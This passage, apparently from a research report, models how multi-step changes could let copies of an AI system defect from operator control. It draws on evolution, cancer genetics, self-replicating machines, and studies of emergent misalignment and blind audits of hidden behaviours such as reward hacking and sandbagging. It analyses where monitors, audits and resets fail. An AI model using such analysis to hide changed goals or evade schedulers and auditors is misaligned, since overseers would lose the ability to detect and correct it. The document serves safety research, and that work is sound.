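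Durrett and Schmidt also find a wait of more than 100 million years for one pair of changes specified in advance, in a population as small as that of early humans. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether evolution needed any particular pair. Because there are many possible pairs, as Weissman and colleagues point out, some useful combination may arise quickly even if one named combination would take a long time.

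### Retinoblastoma and the age at which cancers appear

Tumours give a more direct estimate of how much difference a second required change makes, because some people are born with the first. Retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children, is inherited in some families, and children who inherit it often develop tumours in both eyes. Cases without a family history nearly always affect only one eye.

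Alfred Knudson, an American geneticist, compared the two forms in 1971, using 48 cases and earlier published reports. He proposed that every tumour needs two mutations. A child with the inherited form has the first in every cell and needs only one more, while in other children both must occur in the same line of retinal cells. If one more mutation is enough, the share of children not yet diagnosed should fall at a steady proportional rate with age. If two are needed, it should fall slowly at first and then faster. Diagnoses of children with tumours in both eyes fitted the first pattern, and diagnoses of children with a tumour in one eye fitted the second.

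Knudson also estimated that a child who inherits the first mutation develops three tumours on average. If tumours arise independently, about 5 per cent of such children should develop none, which fits the observation that a few carriers stay healthy. Haeno and colleagues note that biologists later identified the gene as *RB1*, and that the two events are the loss of its two copies.

The frequencies of the two forms give an estimate of how much the second copy protects. Roughly one child in 30,000 develops the non-inherited form. A child born with one copy already lost develops three tumours, so a working second copy makes a tumour about 100,000 times rarer. Retinal cells multiply rapidly before and shortly after birth, so the previous section's calculation for growing populations applies. If about twenty rounds of division build the retina and either copy can be lost first, a factor of 100,000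 corresponds to a loss rate of about one in four million per copy per division.

The result depends on the assumed number of divisions and on the two losses having equal rates. Knudson estimated that the rates were close. McLaren points out that a cell can also lose the second copy by overwriting it with the damaged one. Where this is common, the second step has a higher rate than the first, and the protection is smaller than a calculation using the first rate for both steps would suggest. Even so, this is about as close as any natural case comes to measuring K, because the inherited form shows directly what happens when only one step remains.

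Most cancers have no such natural comparison, so researchers have tried to estimate the number of steps from patients' ages. In the 1950s, Nordling, and then Armitage and Doll, found that death rates from many adult cancers rise with about the sixth power of age. If a cancer requires K changes in sequence, each occurring at a low, constant rate, the rate of new cancers should rise with age to the power K − 1, so the sixth power suggested about seven steps.

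The method counts slow steps, which can be fewer than the changes a tumour needs. Haeno and colleagues describe a 2004 result by Nowak and others that losing both copies of a protective gene takes two rate-limiting steps in a small population of cells, one in a medium-sized population and none in a large one, although it always takes two mutations. Tunneling theory predicts the same sequence.

The same curve can also arise from fewer steps. In 1957 Armitage and Doll published a model with only two stages, in which cells with the first change multiply faster than their neighbours. As the group of such cells grows, the chance that one of them acquires the second change rises steeply, so cancer rates increase with age much as they would if more changes were needed. Telling the models apart requires direct knowledge of how the intermediate cells grow. An operator who tried to infer K for AI copies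 from the timing of a few defections would have the same problem.

### Valleys in the history of genes

Some valley crossings leave traces in the genes of living species. Transfer RNAs carry amino acids to where a cell builds its proteins. Parts of each molecule fold into stems, held together by matching pairs of RNA letters. A change in one letter breaks the pair and does harm, but a change in the other can restore it. When two species have different but equally good pairs in the same position, some ancestor must have crossed the valley between them.

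*How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (Nelson and Grishin, 2019) describes a study by Meer and colleagues of such switches in the mitochondrial genomes of mammals. They estimated that populations had crossed valleys with a depth of about 50, where depth is 2N times the disadvantage of the intermediate. This is at least ten times deeper than expected if each change had to reach fixation in turn. They obtained nearly the same depth from the share of pairs that are broken at any time, which depends on the balance between new mutations and their removal. Later research found that cells repair a broken pair more often by indirect changes elsewhere than by restoring the pair itself, so the two-change picture is too simple even here.

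Nelson and Grishin asked whether protein genes do the same. No record of the intermediates survives, so they simulated the evolution of short proteins, up to 16 amino acids long, that fold on a grid. A protein's fitness depended on how reliably it folded into its proper shape. They kept the mutation history of every gene in the population, sampled more than 100,000 genes at random and recorded the deepest fitness valley that each one's ancestors had crossed.

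The main simulations had 200 individuals and two new mutations per generation across the whole population, matching the rate in human mitochondria. Over the equivalent of about six million years of human evolution, 36 per cent of the genes crossed a valley deeper than 9, while 7 per cent crossed one deeper than 18 and 3 per cent crossed one deeper than 28. Nelson and Grishin extrapolate that the last figure would rise to about 10 per cent for proteins about twice as long.

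These valleys are deep only relative to the size of the population. With the 2,500 individuals that Nelson and Grishin assume for human mitochondria, a depth of 28 means a disadvantage of about 0.6 per cent. A mutation with that disadvantage would reach fixation about forty billion times less often than a neutral one, so fixation of the intermediates cannot explain the crossings. The supply of mutations can explain them, because at two mutations per generation the population nearly always contains some intermediates, as in the theory for populations with N above 1/μ₀. This supply implies a mutation rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per letter per generation, two thousand times the 10⁻⁸ used for AI copies in the earlier tables.

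In the largest simulated population, 47 per cent of mutations were strongly harmful, 28 per cent nearly neutral and 0.7 per cent useful, which agrees with estimates for mammalian mitochondrial proteins. The simulation cannot show how longer proteins behave, since their dense cores may allow larger compensations but also slow the rate of change. In the deepest crossings, the second mutation mostly restored an amino acid similar to the original at the same position. A gene that does this has crossed a valley but changed little, so these figures do not measure how often genes reach something new.

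McLaren gives HIV as an example that biologists can observe in patients. In about half of people with HIV, the virus switches from one protein on the surface of human cells to another as its point of entry. Theory, observation and experiment all suggest that the switch passes through less fit intermediates and that the virus gets past them by tunneling. HIV mutates quickly and a patient carries a great many virus particles, so both conditions for frequent crossing hold within one person.

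### Crossings that nobody sees

The evidence from cells, parasites and programs agrees with the theory on the size of the effect. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per step, the formulas predict that a two-step change is between about 3,000 and a hundred million times slower than a one-step change, depending on how strongly selection acts against the intermediate. Comparing inherited with ordinary retinoblastoma gives a factor of 100,000, and comparing the two malaria drugs gives about a hundred million, which is probably an overestimate. Requiring a second step clearly protects against the change, but the protection was not complete in any of these cases.

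Agreement within a range that spans more than four orders of magnitude is a weak test, though. Predicting a waiting time requires knowing, before the crossing happens, how many steps it takes and how much the intermediate steps reduce fitness. In nature, researchers have nearly always inferred both afterwards, and their estimates have changed as methods improved. For chloroquine resistance, the estimate fell from the four or more changes seen in resistant parasites to a minimum of two for any transport of the drug. Armitage and Doll inferred seven steps from cancer deaths, but their own later model had two. Even after genome sequencing and 270 replays, Blount and colleagues could say only that at least two mutations had enabled citrate use.

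Nearly all the records also leave out crossings that never happened. Nobody publishes a paper to report that parasites have failed to combine two particular mutations against a drug, or compiles statistics on tumours that stopped one change short. Known crossings are therefore a selected sample that favours routes with few steps and intermediates that reduce fitness only slightly. Applying their average rate to one particular route would probably predict its completion too soon. Estimates of the total risk are biased towards being too low, because they leave out routes that nobody has thought of.

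The exceptions are two experiments in which researchers counted the failures. Of the 270 clones that Blount replayed, 257 produced no cells that could use citrate, and 27 of the 50 rewarded Avida populations never evolved the complex function. Both experiments depended on restarting many populations from the same saved state, which is far easier with software than with bacteria.

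## Published arguments about copying errors in machines and AI systems

An operator of AI copies can compare every new file bit by bit with a master copy, whereas a bacterium corrects most of its copying errors without one. If such comparisons caught every change that matters, the per-step rate μ would be practically zero, and the number of steps would make no difference. People have argued for decades about how far this holds, first for self-replicating machines and later for AI systems.

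### Votes among duplicates

*AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument for near-perfect copying, starting from digital error correction.

The simplest way to guard against errors is to store each bit (a single 0 or 1) several times and go by the majority. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of being wrong, the majority of three duplicates has about a 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being wrong, because at least two must be wrong. With five duplicates, at least three must be wrong, and the chance falls to about 10⁻²³. Each further pair of duplicates makes a wrong majority roughly thirty million times rarer. For long files, error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

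Running a program takes more care than storing a file, because a wrong result feeds into later steps. To guard against this, engineers can split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on only the most common result. A longer computation has more opportunities for error, so each part has to be more reliable. But at the error rate above, a computation thirty million times as long needs only two more duplicates of each part. In general, the hardware needed grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of operations, w, so the total work grows as w log w. The idea dates to work by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. Forethought adds that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that engineers rarely use the method.

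An online reply linked from the report contains an estimate of the storage needed to keep one petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) intact for a billion years. It assumes that a bit flips with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day, a figure for working memory, which is probably less stable than a disk. It also assumes that once a day the computer resets all copies of each bit to the value that most of them hold. The table shows the results.

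| Duplicates of each bit | Flips in one day that corrupt the group | Expected wrong bits after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 2 | About 2 million |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The scheme has the same structure as a defection that needs several steps. With five duplicates, corruption takes three changes (K = 3), and the daily vote works like a restore that ends every unfinished lineage. Long-term risk therefore rises with the square of the interval between votes. Voting weekly instead of daily would make corruption 49 times more frequent, an increase this design could easily tolerate.

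All of this assumes that errors are independent. If one memory fault in a billion damaged three bits of the same group at once, the expected number of wrong bits with five duplicates would be about 200 million, not 0.0001. Forethought considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger accidents, such as a meteor hitting the computer. Keeping duplicates in different places and replacing any that fail protects against such accidents. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its data each day and somebody replaces lost data within a day, the probability that all five sites fail together within a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Five duplicates at each of five sites take 25 times the original storage, a small amount if only a few crucial files need it.

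Ordinary faults are the more likely reason that errors in AI copies would not be independent. A fault in the program that distributes the files would reach every site, and so would a wrong file saved as the trusted original. The copies would then agree with each other, and a vote would confirm the error. Forethought argues that large accidents are usually noticed, because somebody sees them happen or the system breaks at once. A subtle error in a file that still works would not be noticed in either way.

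### Machines built so that a changed copy fails

A designer can also accept that errors will happen and prevent altered machines from reproducing. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, regard the ability to evolve as a defect in any machine that builds copies of itself. They start from the standard requirements for evolution: things that multiply, offspring that resemble their parents, and occasional differences that offspring inherit. Without inherited differences, the machines can still multiply, but selection has no new variants to act on.

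One of their proposals is a checksum, a number that a program computes from the whole list of instructions and that almost any change to the list would alter. If the number is wrong, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. In tunneling theory, this gives every intermediate a δ of 1, the largest fitness disadvantage in the earlier two-step example.

The protection depends on the check staying intact. If each machine tests its offspring with its own working routine, an offspring with a damaged routine fails the test. The damage would therefore have to occur in a machine that has already passed its test and is running. If that machine copies its running program instead of the stored original, its descendants inherit the damage, and any later change goes undetected. Like the broken report in the three-step example, a damaged check puts its carrier at no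 disadvantage and removes the disadvantage of the steps that follow.

A second proposal is to make designs brittle, so that small changes reliably produce a machine that does not work. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that consciously planned designs tend to be brittle already. Evolved organisms tend not to be, because they developed through a long series of small changes, each of which had to leave a living creature. The argument is persuasive for a machine tool or a conventional program, but a trained neural network is more like an organism. Training produces it through many small adjustments, and developers routinely adjust a finished network further without breaking it. Brittleness would have to come from something added to the network, such as a checksum.

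Errors can be inherited even when the instructions are perfect. Freitas and Merkle report a warning from Chris Phoenix that a misbuilt robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even though the blueprint never changed. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. Something similar could happen if AI copies passed stored notes to their successors. A misleading note could persist through thousands of copy events while the neural-network weights stayed identical to the original and every checksum matched.

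Freitas and Merkle list features that make a self-copying machine less safe, including learning from the environment, passing a versatile memory to offspring and exchanging instructions with other machines. They also advise against dividing the environment into partly separate regions, which agrees with McLaren's result that divided populations can cross valleys sooner. These are engineering judgements without rates, but they suggest that an AI system with memory, teamwork and many separate server clusters is unlikely to be a safe replicator. The list also covers machines that carry no instructions and receive them from outside. The equivalent for AI is a population in which every copy comes directly from the trusted original.

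Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, combine several defences in a planned machine that would build copies of itself on the Moon from local materials. Error-correcting codes would protect its instructions, and its neural networks would have fixed weights so that it could not learn. They acknowledge that keeping the weights completely fixed is difficult, because each machine comes out slightly different and its circuits need some adjustment to work well.

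Ellery and Eiben's other defences are outside the machine. Building each machine would need salt from Earth and certain metals from a depot near the lunar south pole, so withholding either would stop all further copying. This would work whatever had changed in the machine, provided that it could not find a substitute. The equivalent for AI copies would be control over processors and electricity, which even a copy that could evade the scheduler would need. However, Ellery and Eiben expect the central lunar depots to become bottlenecks as the number of machines grows.

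Their plan would also keep the chains of copies short. If each machine builds two more per generation, thirteen generations yield about two million machines, each at most thirteen copy events from the first.

### Probes that wear out and probes that eat their makers

Space scientists have discussed copying errors as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we have seen no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that should have room for many. A probe that built copies of itself from asteroid material and sent them on to other stars could spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Perhaps no probes have arrived because copying errors ruined them on the way.

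Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, bases his model on the cell. Ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome may build faultier ones. In theory, the error rate settles at a stable level if accuracy is above a critical threshold, as it normally is in living cells. Below that threshold, each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

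Kowald assumes that probes are below the critical level. Each replication reduces a probe's quality by 5 per cent, so after n generations 0.95ⁿ remains. Lower-quality probes take longer to replicate. The first replication takes 500 years and the thirtieth about 3,700. Replication stops after about 45 generations, when quality has fallen to a tenth. With stars five light years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years.

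Kowald's model has no separate steps and no change of goal. He stresses that the decay could happen without a single altered bit in the probe's computer, because the errors are in cutting, welding and assembly. All probes in a generation also decay equally, so selection has no better-made lineages to favour. He grants that engineers could avoid the catastrophe, but claims that they would not bother, because greater accuracy slows replication and nobody plans for stars that their probes will reach only tens of thousands of years later. This is the weak point in his answer to the Fermi paradox, since a single civilisation that did bother could fill the galaxy.

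Cutting the probes' loss per generation tenfold, to 0.5 per cent, extends their range only about tenfold, to 460 generations, whereas adding a few more duplicates to a majority vote reduces digital copying errors by many orders of magnitude. Kowald's decay would fairly describe AI copies only if each new copy were an imperfect imitation of the previous one, for example a network trained on its predecessor's answers instead of an exact duplicate of its file.

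Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, consider altered probes that still work well. Designers would presumably program probes to recognise each other, so that none of them used another as raw material. If a mutation breaks this recognition, the altered probe becomes a predator of the original type. With x for the number of original probes and y for the number of predators, and with some letters changed to avoid a clash with the symbols used here, the model is

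dx/dt = ax − bxy − Bx

dy/dt = cxy + (A − g)y + Bx.

The originals multiply at rate a and lose bxy to predators, which gain cxy. Predators also multiply on ordinary raw material at rate A and break down at rate g. Originals turn into predators at rate B.

Chen and colleagues set a to 1, b to 0.5, c to 0.1, A to 0.95, g to 0.2 and B to 0.01. With these values, the predators always grow, at a rate of at least 0.75 per unit of time, because they multiply on raw material faster than they break down. Once their number exceeds (a − B)/b, or about two, the originals lose more probes than they build and die out. The predators then spread in their place about as fast as the originals would have done. In an earlier model by another researcher, predators fed only on other probes, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

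In this model the whole change takes one step, so K is 1. The conversion rate of 1 per cent per unit of time is illustrative, and Chen and colleagues don't specify the unit. They describe errors as building up over many replications before recognition fails, but the equations represent that whole process with the single term Bx. The rate hardly affects the outcome, since the originals also die out if B is zero and a few predators are present at the start. The model therefore covers what happens after a defection but not the waiting time before one. It also treats numbers of probes as continuous quantities, so drift can never eliminate a lone predator.

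The originals survive if A is smaller than g, meaning that predators break down faster than they can multiply on raw material. In one extreme case, with A at zero and predators breaking down 5,000 times faster than the originals multiply, the populations settle at about 47,600 originals and two predators. In tunneling models, checkers likewise keep complete defectors rare permanently if they remove them faster than the defectors can multiply.

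Chen and colleagues nevertheless advise designers against a "kill" code that disables probes once they stop recognising the originals. They fear that linking recognition to the search for raw material would make a single mutation likelier to affect both. The link might also produce predators that live only on the originals, and the total number of probes would then stop growing exponentially. That is bad for someone who wants as many probes as possible of any kind. The advice reverses for an operator who cares about the goal, because a defector that could live only off unaltered copies would be easier to contain.

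Their worry about linked functions carries over to AI copies, but such links can either speed up or slow down defection. If one change disables a safeguard and also brings a new ability, K falls by one. If the change that breaks the safeguard also ruins the copy's ordinary work, the intermediate is at a large disadvantage and the route becomes much slower. Which happens depends on the design.

### Goals that change without any copying error

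Error correction guarantees that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. As Forethought acknowledges, it does not protect a system's goals from changing when the system correctly processes new information. An AI system that does useful work has to learn facts and adjust its habits to new situations. If its goals were in a separate file that learning never changed, error correction could preserve them. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and if the same is true of AI systems, learning something new may occasionally shift a value.

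Shifts seem especially hard to prevent when the concepts a goal refers to change while its wording stays the same. For example, a copy that protects the interests of "users" may learn about automated accounts and start to protect them as users too. The report's three authors think that shifts in values could turn out to be extremely rare, but they say that they cannot identify and exclude every source of them. They are more confident about preserving information than about keeping a learning system's motives fixed.

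Once file errors are negligible, inherited changes of this kind may account for most of μ. Unlike the mutations assumed in the tunneling formulas, they can occur in many copies at once. If a million copies read the same document, it may change all of them in the same way. The first change would then be present throughout the population immediately, without one lineage having to survive by chance. An operator would also be more likely to notice it, because it would show up in a random sample of copies.

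Forethought proposes several remedies that correspond fairly closely to quantities in the theory. An institution could often reset AI systems to a thoroughly tested state, which shortens T, the interval between restores. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell the copy only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. Resets are easy when a task needs little background but harder when a system has to work on something for months, which is also when changes have the most time to build up.

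For the long tasks, the proposal is to use supervisors that have learned less and so have had less opportunity to change. Such a supervisor may not understand every action, but it can block a catastrophic one. In tunneling terms, it selects mainly against complete defectors. A copy whose goal has shifted but which still behaves well would probably pass, so the selective disadvantage δ of the intermediates might stay close to zero.

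Repeated testing is meant to close this gap by putting a system into many simulated situations and looking for bad behaviour. Forethought notes that testing could miss a system that behaves badly only when it recognises an input testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number. The suggested answers are to supervise a system whenever it meets a plainly new kind of input, and to examine its internal computations for signs of changed goals or attempts to detect tests. The three authors accept that it is uncertain how well the second method would work on a complex future system.

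An institution could have many AI systems with slightly different histories judge the same question, then follow the majority. An altered lineage that makes up a millionth of the population would never win such a vote. This protects decisions, but it doesn't stop the lineage from spreading unless the vote also decides which copies to make. Voting also fails if all the systems share a flaw in their reasoning, because an argument that exploits the flaw would convince most of them. A very cautious institution could keep dangerous arguments away from its systems, or even stop philosophical inquiry altogether, but it would lose any chance to correct its own mistakes. Frequent resets would also raise an ethical question if AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally.

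Forethought also considers whether something like a computer virus could evolve by accident among AI systems. It concludes that error correction would remove nearly all low-level errors, that different inputs would cause relatively little variation between systems, and that supervisors could notice a fault that had begun to copy itself. The claim about errors has good support from engineering. The claim about variation needs a measurement, which Forethought does not provide.

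### Whether variation among AI copies is blind

Nobody appears to have applied the theory of stochastic tunneling to copies of an AI system. The probe models have at most one step, and writers on replicators ask whether a machine can evolve at all, not how long a change with several useless steps would take. Arguments about AI and evolution have mostly been about how strong selection among AI systems would be.

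In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky disputed Perry Metzger's claim that selection is as inescapable as gravity wherever competitors pass on their characteristics. His argument was quantitative and used Price's equation, which states that the average of a trait changes in each generation by the covariance between the trait and fitness. Average speed therefore rises if faster copies get copied more, but selection cannot change a goal that all copies share, because the covariance is zero. According to a later summary of the post, strong long-run selection also needs accurate inheritance across many generations, a continuing supply of new variation, and frequent births relative to the size of the population.

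These conditions are hard to meet, which is a good reason to doubt that AI copies would evolve elaborate new abilities by accident. They are a much weaker reason to doubt a defection that needs only a few changes, because tunneling doesn't require selection to favour the intermediate changes, only the complete set.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will vary, pass on their traits and differ in how far they spread, so competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive people and gain power. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can be more or less Darwinian. They argued that the more people use foresight to decide which systems to build and keep, the more the process resembles animal domestication, in which breeders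 can select for obedience. They agreed with Hendrycks that systems that escaped human control and reproduced by themselves would be dangerous.

Their disagreement is largely about the company's scheduler in the three-step example. As long as people or their programs choose which copies to multiply, they can favour obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich's reassurance no longer holds after the last of the three changes, the ability to start copies without the scheduler. Breeding for obedience would also do little against the earlier changes if breeders could not see their effects.

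The formulas assume that variation is blind, meaning that each change happens without regard to what it might later make possible. This is why a valley with several steps takes so long to cross. A designer who knows the intended result can make all the changes at once. If AI systems wrote the training instructions for their successors, and one of them wanted to change the successors' goal, the three steps could arrive in a single copy event and K would be one. Foresight can also help the operator, because an engineer who knows which changes lead towards a defection can look for the first of them and undo it. The need for several steps therefore protects mainly against accidents and very little against a system that is trying to defect.

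## Measurements on present AI systems: how many steps, how visible

The three-step defection used as an example so far has invented values for K, δ and s. Experiments on existing models give some evidence about all three, though none was designed to measure them. In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately altered a model, then measured what else had changed or tested whether an auditor could find the alteration.

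### One narrow change, many behaviours

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that favoured killing people or taking over the world. This effect is usually called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's group had picked after seeing the results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

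Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any of these sets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers to the same requests did not. The effect also appeared when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, which gave it only a score and no harmful text to imitate.

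To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into about two million features and looked for those whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. One of these is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned such characters from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning strengthened them because they made bad advice more likely.

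If one change shifts many behaviours together, the route has one step and the theory of valleys does not apply. In the earlier example with ten million copies, the wait would then be about a hundred generations. Some evidence also supports the earlier idea that one round of training might change a copy's goal and its reporting together. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, though they scored 0 per cent on the main misalignment test.

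The change can also be small. Wang and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a single weight matrix, in the simplest way the method allows, was enough. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, varied the amount of data. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 per cent of its answers to other questions were misaligned. A random 5 per cent of the examples, about 300, gave a slightly higher rate, but 1 per cent was too little. The rate also depended on which examples they used, as one selection of 5 per cent gave a rate of 60 per cent and another gave 20 per cent.

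Wang and colleagues needed far more bad data than Paulo and colleagues, at least a quarter of the training set for health advice and three quarters for code. Correct answers made up the rest of Wang's mixtures, whereas Paulo and colleagues left the rest out. Correct answers evidently counteract the change, and they can also undo it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's broad misalignment almost to zero. The tunneling formulas leave out reversals, so they would overstate the risk from such a change in a lineage that keeps training on ordinary data. Copies that receive no further training would keep the change, though.

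### Where the effect fails or varies

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They tested the models with 240 unfinished sentences and compared them with a model fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the narrow task before broad misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually avoided it.

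Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found it harder to separate misalignment from learning the narrow task. Misalignment grew as the error on the task fell, and none of the learning schedules they tried on Qwen2.5-32B gave clearly better behaviour for the same amount of learning. They ran the schedules on risky financial advice, and this difference in data may explain part of the disagreement with Schreiber and Goldstein, who found misalignment harder to separate from the task after medical fine-tuning than after code.

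In the broadest comparison so far, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours with 3,202 test items, leaving out items from the same field as the training data, and expressed each shift as a fraction of the largest increase still possible. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, and model size did not predict it, contrary to what Schreiber and Goldstein found. The extremes need caution because Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, and the fine-tuning method may have left much of Qwen3.8 unchanged.

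The behaviours do not change together as a fixed set either. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Deception was the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets, and those eight questions measure it poorly. Whether deception is among the changes matters greatly for a defection, because a copy that openly gives harmful answers is easy to catch. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 per cent of the time, often enough that a copy's first users would notice.

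Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they cannot tell how much of the variation is due to chance. When Qwen2.5-14B received bad and good training data in turn, its misalignment rose sharply with the bad data and fell soon after the good data returned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reports this result, suggests that both changes may be brittle surface effects. If so, emergent misalignment is a poor model for a lasting change of goal, and K for such a change remains unknown.

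### Trained changes and random errors

All these results concern trained changes, not random copying errors. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights together in whatever direction makes the training answers more likely, while a storage fault alters a few weights at random. The results are therefore evidence about K when a training pipeline goes wrong, but they do not show how often file copying would produce the same change.

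In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested random changes in tiny models with 10,761 weights. Each model produced a short program that copied the model's weights and altered a few of them at random. Selection favoured models whose program also played a simple game well, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The average score rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent, then stalled.

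At the highest mutation rate, one weight in 10,000 per copy, most populations died out because broken copying programs accumulated faster than selection removed them. In twelve others, a mutation disabled the line of the program that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact and μ was zero. Copying a model's file exactly makes μ zero from the start, and Hintze concludes that a lineage that copies itself this way cannot evolve.

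Most random changes that affected these models were nearly lethal, so intermediates had a δ near one. This probably does not carry over to large models, because Hintze's models had memorised a program in which one wrong character can be fatal, and large networks are much less brittle.

Hintze also describes a mode that nobody seems to have tested, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on text that its descendants inherit and alter. The results on emergent misalignment would apply directly to this mode, since a few hundred bad examples in the inherited text could amount to a single step.

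### Values over successive rounds of self-training

Developers increasingly train models on the models' own answers, selected by a judge that is often another model. Each round of training resembles a generation in evolution. One 2026 experiment used the mathematics of selection to forecast where a value ends up after several rounds. It used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, first fine-tuned either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code.

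In each round the model wrote six answers to every prompt, the judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The forecast relied on two measurements. *Spread* is how much the six answers differ in the value, and *agreement* is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product predicts how far the kept answers differ from the average answer. This is the covariance in Price's equation, applied to answers instead of organisms.

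Across 367 rounds, the product accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in that difference. Spread, agreement and the make-up of the first six answers, all measured in round one, predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. In a single trial, a run that had climbed almost to the top of the scale reversed direction after the experimenter replaced the judge with one that always preferred the less risky answer. The forecasts were wrong mainly where agreement shifted during a run. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these shifts sent some runs up and others down.

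These runs show no fitness valley. Wherever the judge's preferences correlate with a value, selection favors every small move in the direction the judge prefers, and most of the movement came in the first few rounds. Where the agreement is zero, the value sits on a fitness plateau and only noise moves it. Restoring the model every few rounds would do little good unless the operator also changed the judge, because the same judge would push the restored copy in the same direction. The experiment followed single models over a few rounds, so it did not test how altered lineages compete.

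### How often auditors find a hidden change

A blind audit estimates how visible a finished change is. Researchers train a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and auditors who do not know what the change is try to find it. In a 2025 Anthropic study, the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a system scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. It also reports that in another study, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

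Four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed, so Sheshadri and colleagues automated the audit. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained these models not to admit the behaviour. A program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

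| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Results of a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing the first words of answers, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
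| Having the model continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |

Access to the model's internals helped the investigator less than having many varied prompts. How the model had acquired its behaviour mattered just as much. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing.

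Multiplying such a rate by the share of copies audited in each generation gives a value for δ. Suppose an operator audits one copy in a thousand per generation with ordinary chat. The audits would remove about one altered copy in 2,800 each generation, which is between five and six times the threshold in the two-step example. If intermediates were as easy to find as these finished changes, their chance of success would fall to about 9 per cent of the neutral value. With ten million copies, this auditing would require ten thousand audits per generation.

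The calculation is optimistic for several reasons. The investigator program searched on the premise that every model had something to find, and it could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. An operator would be looking for a few altered copies among millions of normal ones, where false alarms matter. The program's success also depended heavily on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Auditing more copies would barely raise δ for a change that this method almost never finds.

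### Half-finished changes

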